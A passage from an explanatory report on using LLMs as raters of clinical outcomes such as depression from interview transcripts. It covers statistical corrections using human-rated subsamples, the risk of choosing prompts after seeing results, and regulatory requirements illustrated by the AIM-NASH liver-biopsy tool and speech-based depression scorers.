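The human labels are also an imperfect standard. A difference with a p-value of 0.06 counts as absent and one with a p-value of 0.04 counts as present, although the evidence for the two is almost the same. Some of the models' false positives may therefore be real differences that narrowly missed significance with the human labels. The risk of error was highest for results near the 0.05 threshold, but it remained substantial further away.

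Larger models and more accurate labels reduced the risk, but it fell only from 37 percent for Llama models with 8 billion parameters to 32 percent for those with 70 billion. Choosing the model that did best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Prompt style made little difference on average. High agreement between human raters did not predict a low risk, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee one. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the risk was about 20 percent.

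None of the tasks involved clinical speech. The texts included tweets, news articles and party manifestos. The risk varied from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some tasks on political ideology. About half the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, and the keyword itself may influence a model's labels. The 31 percent figure therefore can't be applied to ratings of depression or coherence, but clinical ratings can go wrong in the same way.

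The problem persists with newer models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models use the same rubric to rate how exposed occupations are to AI. One estimate of the effect on the labour market was significantly negative with some models' ratings and positive but not significant with others.

Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) report more optimistic results in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, research supported by OpenAI. They compared GPT with human labels on more than 1,000 tasks and found it generally indistinguishable from human raters, whatever the exact prompt. This is compatible with Baumann and colleagues' results, because labels can be accurate on average while their errors differ between two groups. Asirvatham and colleagues also warn that uncorrected labels can bias an estimate.

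### Correcting an average

Researchers can correct the group averages by having people rate a random subsample of the transcripts:

corrected average = model's average over all transcripts + average of (human score − model score) in the subsample

In the depression trial, suppose human raters score 50 randomly chosen transcripts from each group.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average, 400 transcripts | 14.0 | 14.0 |
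| Human minus model, 50 transcripts | −2.1 | −3.9 |
| Corrected average | 11.9 | 10.1 |

The estimated effect is now −1.8 points, close to the true −2. It is uncertain because humans checked only some of the transcripts. For one group, with N transcripts of which humans rated n,

squared standard error = (SD of human scores)² / N + (SD of the differences)² × (1/n − 1/N)

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if humans rated everyone, and the second arises because humans rate only n transcripts. If human scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the differences between human and model scores have a standard deviation of 3.5, the squared standard error is 0.28 per group, and the 95 percent interval for the treatment effect runs from −3.3 to −0.3. With the 100 human ratings alone, the margin of error would be 2.0 points instead of 1.5, too wide to detect a 2-point effect reliably.

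*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for machine-learning predictions in general. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have used the same formula to estimate an average since the 1970s.

Mozer also warns against calculating one correction for the whole trial. The average difference across both groups is −3.0, and subtracting 3 points from every score gives both groups an average of 11.0, so the treatment still appears to have no effect. More human ratings would not help, because any correction shared by both groups cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. They have to calculate a separate correction for each group.

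The correction is valid even if the model is poor, but a poor model saves little human work. The next table shows how many human ratings per group would alone give the same precision as 50 human ratings combined with 400 model scores, if the two sets of scores are equally spread out.

| Correlation between model and human | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 167 | 172 |
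| 0.75 | 89 | 98 |
| 0.60 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.40 | 43 | 58 |

At a correlation of 0.40, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's scores a weight that falls towards zero as they become less informative. Many of the correlations in the studies above lie between 0.4 and 0.75, where using the model is equivalent to adding about 10 to 50 human ratings to the original 50. In Lin's depression interviews, too, such a correction only slightly improved the estimate of how common depression was.

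### Correcting a regression

Researchers often want to adjust for age, baseline symptoms or clinic, which requires a regression. For a linear regression, prediction-powered inference first estimates the coefficients from the model's scores for everyone. Then, in the subsample, it regresses the difference between the human and model scores (human minus model) on the same variables, and adds the two sets of coefficients. If treatment is the only variable, the model's scores give a coefficient of 0 and the differences give −3.9 − (−2.1) = −1.8, so the sum is again −1.8. For logistic regression, the method applies the same kind of correction to the equations that determine the coefficients.

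Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, creates a corrected outcome for every transcript and puts those outcomes into the regression:

corrected outcome = prediction + (human score − prediction) / probability of human rating

The second term applies only to transcripts that a human rated. The prediction comes from a statistical model that estimates the human score from the LLM's score and other information about the person. Researchers train this model on other human-rated transcripts so that it can't memorise the score it has to predict.

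In the trial, the probability of a human rating is 50/400, or one in eight, so each human-rated transcript also represents seven that no human rated. If the prediction for a patient is 14 and the human score is 11, her corrected outcome is 14 − 3 × 8 = −10. No person could score −10, but the corrected outcomes average out correctly across a group.

Egami and colleagues show that correction matters even when labels are accurate. In one simulation, the LLM's labels were 90 percent accurate, but the 95 percent confidence intervals computed from the uncorrected labels contained the true value only 40 percent of the time.

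*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four collections of text. On average, both came closer to the results of full expert labelling than a small expert sample did alone. Design-based supervised learning was usually better, but on one collection it did worse than the expert sample alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Simpler quantities may need fewer labels, since Egami and colleagues used 100 to get nearly correct confidence intervals for the share of texts in a category.

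Baumann and colleagues report less favourable results for corrections, which reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and LLM labels. That comparison makes the mixed labels look better than they were, because they gave false positives for 30 percent or more of the hypotheses without a real difference. Compared with human labels alone, which is the more informative test, the corrections did slightly worse on average. A research team that can afford 1,000 human ratings may therefore gain little from an LLM.

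### What the correction depends on

Researchers have to select the transcripts for human rating at random, with a known, nonzero chance of selection for each one. They can check long interviews more often than short ones if they account for it in the calculation, but they can't just use whichever transcripts a busy clinician happened to rate. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) deals with a trial in which a representative subsample was not feasible, and the correction then needs further assumptions.

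The sample also has to include transcripts that the model labelled negative. In an example from job advertisements in *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026), the LLM tended to miss the better-paid remote jobs, so the pay gap between remote and other jobs looked nearly 40 percent too small. Checking only the jobs labelled remote revealed nothing wrong. A clinic that reviews only the patients its model flags could miss the same kind of error. Farahat's human check covered both groups and was blind, and raters in a trial should likewise not know who received the treatment.

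The same model configuration has to score every transcript. If the provider updates the model after it has scored the human-rated transcripts, the correction is based on the old model's errors. The model also must not have learned from the human ratings used to correct it, unless the researchers use a version of the method designed for this, such as *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

The correction's main weakness is that it treats the human rating as the truth. If human raters also give talkative people higher depression scores, the corrected result will contain their bias. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) offers a partial remedy. An expert reviews a random part of the human-rated sample, and a second correction uses the expert's labels to adjust for errors in the other human labels. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the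 typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert-reviewed labels. The method then treats the expert's label as the truth, and that label may still differ from the patient's actual condition.

Correcting a group's average doesn't make any individual patient's score accurate. Subtracting 3.9 points from every score in the treatment group would correct the average, but quiet patients' scores would then be too low and very talkative patients' scores would still be too high. A clinic that makes decisions about individual patients still has to validate the individual scores.

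### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

A significance test at the 0.05 level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive for one analysis chosen in advance. If a researcher tries 20 configurations with independent results and reports the best one, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. In practice, every configuration rates the same transcripts, so the results are correlated and the chance is lower. Rating errors that differ between the groups being compared raise it, because each configuration can then have a false-positive rate well above 5 percent.

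Baumann and colleagues tested hypotheses with no real difference and, for 94 percent of them, found at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a false positive. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70 percent. Without intending to cheat, a researcher who expects the treatment to work may blame a disappointing result on an unclear prompt and revise the prompt until the result looks right. Other people can rerun the final prompt on the same transcripts and get the same result, so replicating the finding this way would not reveal that the prompt was chosen for its result.

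Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data. For an LLM rater, the plan has to include the full configuration and the rules for invalid answers. Pre-registration works well if researchers register before recording any interviews, but it is weaker when the transcripts already exist, because a researcher can run the model privately and register the configuration that gave the desired result.

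In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering everything except the model, then using the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect, including judging which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. In about 73 percent of cases on both tasks, a configuration that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next.

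The criterion for a false effect was lenient, however. In the food task, the model only had to choose the later day in at least 53 percent of about 100 pairs, which random guessing would do about 31 percent of the time. Many of the false effects were therefore probably due to chance and would not be expected to recur with another model. The median time between model releases is only ten days, but a clinical team would still have to validate the new model.

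A trial team can more simply have a colleague withhold the list of who received the treatment until the team has fixed the configuration, so nobody can choose a prompt by its effect on the result. The team can still compare prompts by their agreement with human ratings, on transcripts it sets aside for this.

Correcting with human ratings limits the harm from trying many analyses, because each corrected analysis estimates the result that full human rating would give. Researchers still need these precautions, though, because they could try 20 corrected analyses and report the best. The plan should therefore also specify how many transcripts humans will rate, how the team will select them and which correction it will use.

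## What regulators require when software does the rating

A research team that corrects its ratings with a human-rated sample has to convince reviewers and readers. A drug company that uses such ratings to seek approval for a treatment also has to convince a regulator, as does a company that sells the rater to clinics.

If psychologists use an LLM to score depression from interviews in a study of how mood relates to sleep, no regulator has to approve the rater. If a drug company uses the scores to show that an antidepressant works, the scores become a trial endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, and the company needs evidence that a change in the score reflects a change in depression. The company can make this case for its own drug, or the rater's owner can apply for qualification, which lets any drug company use the rater for a stated purpose. If a clinic uses the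 score to decide who gets an appointment, the rater is probably a medical device, and its maker has to show that it is safe and effective for that use.

Some software is exempt from medical device rules in the United States because it only supports a clinician's judgement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says one consideration is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A score alone doesn't allow this. If the software also quotes the transcript, the clinician has something to review, but the quotations may not be what produced the score.

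### AIM-NASH, a qualified rater of liver biopsies

The rules are easiest to understand through an example from liver disease. Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH) is a severe form of fatty liver disease. In drug trials, pathologists examine slides of liver tissue and score fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen ("ballooned") cells from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree on these scores. AIM-NASH, software made by the Boston company PathAI, scores digital images of the same slides.

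The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted its favourable opinion on the tool, which PathAI (2025) now calls AIM-MASH AI Assist, on 27 February 2025. It published the evidence in *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the tool on 8 December 2025, almost six years after first meeting PathAI about it in January 2020, according to the company's timeline. Each dated version of GPT-4o will have been available for less than half that time.

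AIM-NASH is qualified only to help a single central pathologist score biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, to select patients and measure outcomes. The slides must come from one model of scanner. An equivalent qualification for an LLM rater would specify the interview, the language, the patients and the transcription software.

PathAI's main test used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Pairs of expert pathologists set the reference scores, with a third breaking ties. Eight other pathologists scored the slides unaided, at least three per slide, and six more scored them with AIM-NASH. The table gives each group's weighted kappa with the reference. The weights are proportional to the size of a disagreement, not to its square as in the empathy study, so these kappas can't be compared with that study's.

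| Feature | With AIM-NASH | Unaided | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.04) |
| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.04) |

PathAI had to show that using the tool lowered agreement by less than 0.1, and it did so for every feature. The kappa of 0.42 was higher than pathologists achieved alone, though it would look poor in a paper about LLM raters.

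Individual pathologists working unaided were a fairly easy comparison, though, because in a trial the tool and one pathologist would replace a panel of three. EMA raised this, and PathAI ran a further analysis. The assisted scores agreed with the reference slightly less well than a second panel's did, but the difference was within the margin. Agreement on fat and scarring was also lower than experts had reached in some earlier studies. EMA accepted the tool anyway, partly because its scores were very repeatable.

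When PathAI ran the software five times, the scores agreed perfectly. Rescanning the same slides on three different days gave the same score 93 to 96 percent of the time, and scanning them at three different sites did so 85 to 91 percent of the time. PathAI aimed to show agreement above 85 percent, but across sites it could do so with statistical confidence only for ballooning. EMA cites published figures in which a single pathologist who rereads the same slides gives the same score 55 to 72 percent of the time. Scanning affects the software's scores much as transcription affects an LLM rater's.

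### How much the human reviewer can change

FDA (2025) describes pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation. They look at the slide and the tool's scores, then accept or reject each score. In the workflow EMA reviewed, however, a pathologist who differs from the tool by one point accepts its score, and a difference of two points sends the slide to a second pathologist. Ballooning has only three levels, so unless the sample is unusable or shows another disease, a pathologist can overrule that score only by rating the slide at the opposite end of the scale.

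The rule is meant to keep individual pathologists' habits out of the results. It also means that review catches gross errors but leaves one-point errors in place, even though a one-stage change in scarring can decide whether a patient counts as improved. Suppose a trial applied the same rule to an LLM that scored each depression symptom from 0 to 3, and the treatment made patients more talkative. If the LLM scored talkative patients one point too high, a clinician could review every transcript and still approve the inflated scores.

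Rejections have been very rare so far. The EMA advises drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on whose scores they use for the rejected slides.

PathAI also had to test the coloured overlays that show where the tool found each feature. Three pathologists judged 160 small image frames per feature. For ballooning, the overlays were adequate in 87 percent of the frames that contained it, but the lower bound of the confidence interval was 83 percent, below the target of 85, so the study formally failed. The EMA accepted this because the pathologist also examines the slide. AIM-NASH calculates its scores from the overlays, which gives them one advantage over an LLM's quotations.

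### A locked version

PathAI locked the model before the validation began. It recorded the architecture and weights, fixed the version of all software used in development, and kept a frozen copy of the environment so that it could reproduce old results. The qualification applies only to the locked tool. PathAI has to assess every change, including bug fixes, and major changes require a new validation and perhaps a new qualification. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification, so each drug company that relies on AIM-NASH has to document even minor changes when it applies to sell its drug.

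The next table compares these requirements with what the maker of an LLM rater could supply.

| Asked of AIM-NASH | Closed model | Stored open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A defined use | yes | yes |
| Comparison with experts | yes, for the version tested | yes |
| Same input, same score | not guaranteed | very nearly, on fixed hardware and software |
| Human review | yes | yes |
| Locked version | weights only, until the provider withdraws them | yes |
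| Record of every change | only the provider has it | yes |
| Description of the training data | rarely | rarely |

Anyone with transcripts and trained raters can do the comparison with experts. The requirements in the lower rows of the table are harder for closed models to meet. The training data matter because PathAI could show that none of its validation slides were in the training set. The maker of an LLM rater can show the same by recording new interviews, which cannot be in any existing model's training data. A stored open-weight model could therefore meet most of the requirements, but its maker would still have to pay for roughly 1,500 expertly rated interviews.

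### Changes planned in advance

Device makers have more freedom to change their software. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each, provided the device remains safe and effective. Most makers of AI devices do not use such plans, according to the research letter described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

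A predetermined change control plan might suit an LLM rater well. The maker could promise to move to a newer model only if, on 500 stored transcripts, agreement with clinicians falls by no more than 0.05, the average score shifts by less than half a point, and fewer than 5 percent of patients cross the cut-off. FDA would review that rule once. But the plan covers only changes that the maker controls. If the model's provider alters the serving software without telling the maker, the maker cannot run the test first.

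In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to other companies' models. Arnold & Porter report that the options for handling a change range from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Comments closed on 19 October. The paper is not even draft guidance, so it imposes no duties.

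In the same paper, FDA considers testing generative devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in practice. This could include shadow deployment, in which the software scores real patients but nobody acts on the scores. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes one of the agency's concerns, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. An LLM rater that can return only a digit from 0 to 3 has few possible outputs, but its inputs remain unlimited because patients can say anything.

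### Credibility in drug decisions

In January 2025, FDA issued separate draft guidance for AI that supports decisions about drugs. It was still a draft in late August 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA recommends that a company first state the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. The company would then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. It would write a plan for testing the model in proportion to that risk, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

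The same LLM rater could therefore need very different amounts of evidence in two trials. If its depression score is the only primary endpoint, an error could put an ineffective drug on the market. If it only selects interviews for a second clinician to rate, and clinicians' scores decide the result, the same error does much less harm.

### European duties

EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH concerns drug trials and does not change the duties under EU device law or the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk, so the maker has to manage risks, document the system and its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act requires no new assessment for changes that the maker specified in the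 original one, because they do not count as substantial modifications. The American change control plan works similarly.

The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on those models, with exceptions for some open models. That helps with disclosure, but documentation of a general model can't show how well the model rates depression.

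### Evidence from a third party

Covington reports that FDA expects the maker of a device that relies on another company's model to evaluate the finished device. This is reasonable, since only the device maker knows the rubric, the patients and the cut-off. The device maker can measure agreement with clinicians, repeatability and differences between groups without the model provider's help, but it cannot supply the training data or a list of changes to the service.

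One possible solution in FDA's discussion paper is a voluntary "master file". The provider would send FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the provider's permission. FDA could examine details that the device maker never sees. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out that the file would not authorise the model for any use. Clinics would also know no more about the model than before. A provider with a billion users may see little reason to prepare a file for a few makers of psychiatric software. A clinic might benefit more from a contract that guaranteed a fixed version of the model for a set number of years and notice of every change.

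### Speech scorers on the market

When FDA qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025, it called it the first AI drug development tool it had qualified, so it had not qualified any AI rater of speech before then. Companies sell such raters, but it is uncertain whether any regulator has qualified one since then or has cleared one as a device for a psychiatric or cognitive condition.

Canary Speech (2026) offers software that screens adults for depression and anxiety by analysing speech patterns. The "regulatory approval" section of its entry in a public registry lists only certificates and statements of compliance for privacy, information security and AI management, none of which concerns the accuracy of the scores.

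More than 80 schools in Cincinnati used an app from Clarigent Health that transcribed and analysed counselling sessions to assess students' risk of suicide. The company appears to have closed in early 2025, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025). Unless it handed its model to someone else, nobody can now check a score still in a student's file.

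Kintsugi, a company in Berkeley, sought FDA clearance for software that estimated depression and anxiety from a short speech sample, based more on how people spoke than on what they said. On 11 February 2026 it announced that it was closing because it could not get clearance in time, according to AI Directory (2026). Sources conflict on whether it ever filed an application. In slides prepared for FDA, Kintsugi referred to a study "in its FDA De Novo submission", De Novo being the route for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the consultancy Innolitics, says that the company spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed. Neither source indicates that FDA rejected the device.

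In its closing statement, Kintsugi announced that it was releasing its models and methods, which it had developed with $30 million of investment. Anyone can now download the scorer. The company had trained and tested it on recordings of about 35,000 people, who each talked for about a minute on a neutral subject such as a hobby. Kintsugi also published the *dam-dataset*, which contains the model's scores for some 15,000 recordings and the speakers' questionnaire results, age, sex and ethnicity. Researchers can use these to set cut-offs and to check whether the errors differ between groups. They can't confirm that the released model produces those scores, because Kintsugi withheld the recordings to protect the speakers' privacy.

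Earlier evidence may not apply to the released model either. *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025), which accompany an evaluation of the first version of Kintsugi's model, describe a four-layer network. The released model is an adapted version of Whisper-Small, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, according to a copy of its model card. These appear to be different models, so a clinic can't assume the accuracy measured for the first version holds for the released one.

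Other people have already begun to change the model. *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights* is a copy that an outsider compressed for small devices. Compression may change the scores, as Lin's depression experiment suggested, so anyone who wants to use this copy should first compare its scores with the original's. While Kintsugi was in business, it could have run that comparison and warned its customers of any fault. The model can now stay in use indefinitely, but a company that builds a device on it will have to produce the clinical evidence and monitor the results itself.
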